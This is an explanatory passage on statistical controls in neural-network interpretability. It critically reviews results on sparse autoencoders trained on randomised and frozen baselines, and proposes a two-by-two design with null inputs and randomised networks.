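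Later research suggests that uniqueness is the harder problem. According to the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, which tries to match parts of a network to the steps of a simpler algorithm. They proved that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. Li and colleagues' tests of attention heads, described earlier, deal with chance and selection, but other sets of heads could still explain the result.

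### Objections to the statistical view

The dead-salmon paper concludes that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty and explicit nulls. It responds to five other positions.

The paper argues that many proposed improvements to interpretability methods are themselves statistical controls, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's flexibility. This is its reply to researchers who expect better methods to solve these problems without a new statistical framework. Even if each network implements one true algorithm, as other researchers believe, they need evidence that singles it out. Preferring simple explanations helps, but the example with $A$ and $B$ shows that it can leave more than one.

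Another proposal treats explanations as descriptive statistics of the network's function that make no causal claims. This works for describing observed patterns but not for claiming that a particular component carries out a particular step.

The most persuasive objection is the pragmatic one that engineers may care only whether an explanation helps with a task. The flagged windows in the earlier SP1 example were useful for choosing laboratory targets, whatever the reason. The paper answers that a measure of usefulness needs a null too. That is right if the question is whether the trained model was necessary, but the null matters less if the explanation already works well enough and is easy to produce. The paper does not require a null for exploratory research, which aims to generate hypotheses, or for studies of what people understand from an explanation.

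### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders are a good test of these ideas because researchers often judge them by how meaningful their features look. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j.$$

The encoder computes the coefficients $z_j$, most of which are zero. The decoder stores the directions $d_j$, which far outnumber the dimensions of $x$. Training adjusts both parts so that a few active features reconstruct $x$ as accurately as possible. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one concept used by the model.

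Heap and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. They also fed the trained models random noise in place of token embeddings, drawing new noise every time a token appeared. For each autoencoder, they took 100 features and had another language model describe what activated each one. They then marked certain tokens in texts and had the same language model judge, from the description, whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance.

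In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Several measures of reconstruction were also similar for both versions. The gap in interpretability scores was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which trained models did clearly better than random ones, one using a single-layer language model and the other chess games.

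Defenders of sparse autoencoders accepted the result but disputed what it implies. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that random networks still produce features that respond to a single token, which are the easiest to explain because "activates on this token" describes them completely. The commenter notes that all three example features from randomised models in the paper's appendix are of this kind. The thread also quotes a 2023 test by the AI company Anthropic, in which many features of a small random model responded to one token and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest.

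Three examples are not many, but Heap and colleagues' data support this explanation. In an analysis they call preliminary, they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in randomised ones. A fairer comparison would score only features that respond to several tokens, in both kinds of model. Until then, the overlap shows that the average interpretability score is a poor measure of learning. It doesn't show that the trained model's features are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues also say that their result doesn't rule out learned features.

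### Frozen autoencoders on trained models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. The activations still contain everything the language model learned, so this null tests only whether the autoencoder's training matters.

One study compared three baselines with fully trained autoencoders. The first froze the decoder's directions at random values, and the second froze the encoder's weights at random values. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

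The abstract reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing measures how well the most relevant feature predicts a concept. Causal editing changes features to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts stay the same. The following results are for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of the model Gemma-2-2B.

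| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The headline 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which scores only 0.554 on causal editing. The headline 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.659 on probing.

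"Match" also overstates the wider results. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with baselines across two language models, making 30 comparisons for each measure. The trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Each test used three random seeds, so some of the non-significant results may reflect low statistical power.

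The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature orthogonal to that start, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction almost never starts with a similarity of 0.8 or more to a given feature, and infer that the decoder must be combining nearly fixed random directions. Their calculation does not rule out partial alignment, which might be enough for editing.

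Their own results partly support this objection. Causal editing scored 0.562 when the decoder was frozen at directions drawn uniformly at random. Letting the directions move until their similarity to the starting directions fell to 0.95 raised the score to 0.681, and limits of 0.90 and 0.80 gave 0.712 and 0.728. Scores vary by up to about 0.05 between seeds, so only the first increase is clear. Sparse probing shows no such trend, with all four scores between 0.637 and 0.669.

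Causal editing is uninformative in the other layers they tested. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, every autoencoder scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for its trained counterpart. Similar scores near 0.5 are therefore not evidence that random features edit as well as learned ones.

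The study's case against using reconstruction to measure feature recovery is stronger. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they trained explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

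### What the autoencoder metrics can still support

Each metric still supports a limited claim. Explained variance measures how well a few features summarise the activations. A high interpretability score means a short description predicts when a feature is active. Causal editing scores well above 0.5 show that changing the features can change the model's answers in a targeted way, which may be enough for an engineer's purposes.

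Sparse probing is the easiest to overinterpret because it picks the best of 73,728 features in Gemma, and some of them will track a concept by chance. Its score therefore needs to be compared with a null that repeats the selection. In all these cases, the difference from the randomised version is more informative than the score. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of autoencoder and comparing it with them on each metric separately.

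A large gap would still not show that a particular feature is the right unit of explanation. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds can learn different features, and EleutherAI, a research group, notes that the architecture may affect how much they differ. A claim about a feature is therefore safer when that feature reappears across seeds.

### A two-by-two design

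The analyst can combine an input null with a randomised-model null by running real and null inputs through both the trained network and randomised copies. Heap and colleagues tested three of these four combinations, but did not run noise through a random transformer. Their small simulations suggest the missing combination could matter. When they passed unstructured noise through a random two-layer network, the output was almost as easy to describe with a few features as the output from structured inputs.

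The table gives invented values for average motif coverage in each cell. On null inputs, coverage means coverage of the coordinates the motif had in the real window.

| Trained network, real inputs | Trained network, null inputs | Randomised networks, real inputs | Randomised networks, null inputs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | The network learned to use something that the null inputs lack |
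| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.07 | The network learned something that the null inputs preserve, such as composition or typical position |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.07 | The inputs contain structure that even untrained networks pass on |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | The architecture or the attribution method produces the result by itself |
| 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 | The trained network responds strangely to the null inputs, so they are a poor control |

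Let $T$ be the average coverage in a cell. The interaction measures how much more the trained network depends on the real inputs than a random one does:

$$I = (T_{\text{trained, real}} - T_{\text{trained, null}}) - (T_{\text{random, real}} - T_{\text{random, null}}).$$

The interaction is 0.43 in the first row and 0.05 in each of the next three, even though those three rows have very different explanations. The analyst should therefore report all four averages as well as the interaction.

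To test the interaction, the analyst computes the difference between real and null inputs for the trained network and for each of, for example, 99 random networks, then ranks the trained network among them. Using the same null inputs for every network removes some of the noise. With 200 windows and ten null copies of each, the 100 networks require 220,000 attribution maps. As with any test of a single network, the p-value applies only to that network, not to the method used to train it.

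The result can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the four averages are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, in the order of the table. The interaction is 0.10 on the original scale, but there is none on a logarithmic scale, because real inputs double the coverage in both kinds of network. The analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results.

Most researchers hope for the pattern in the first row, but the GC-only classifier can produce it too, because shuffling whole windows breaks up the GC-rich patches around SP1 sites. If the null inputs kept the patch but removed the motif, this classifier would fall in the second row, while a network that had learned the SP1 motif would stay in the first.
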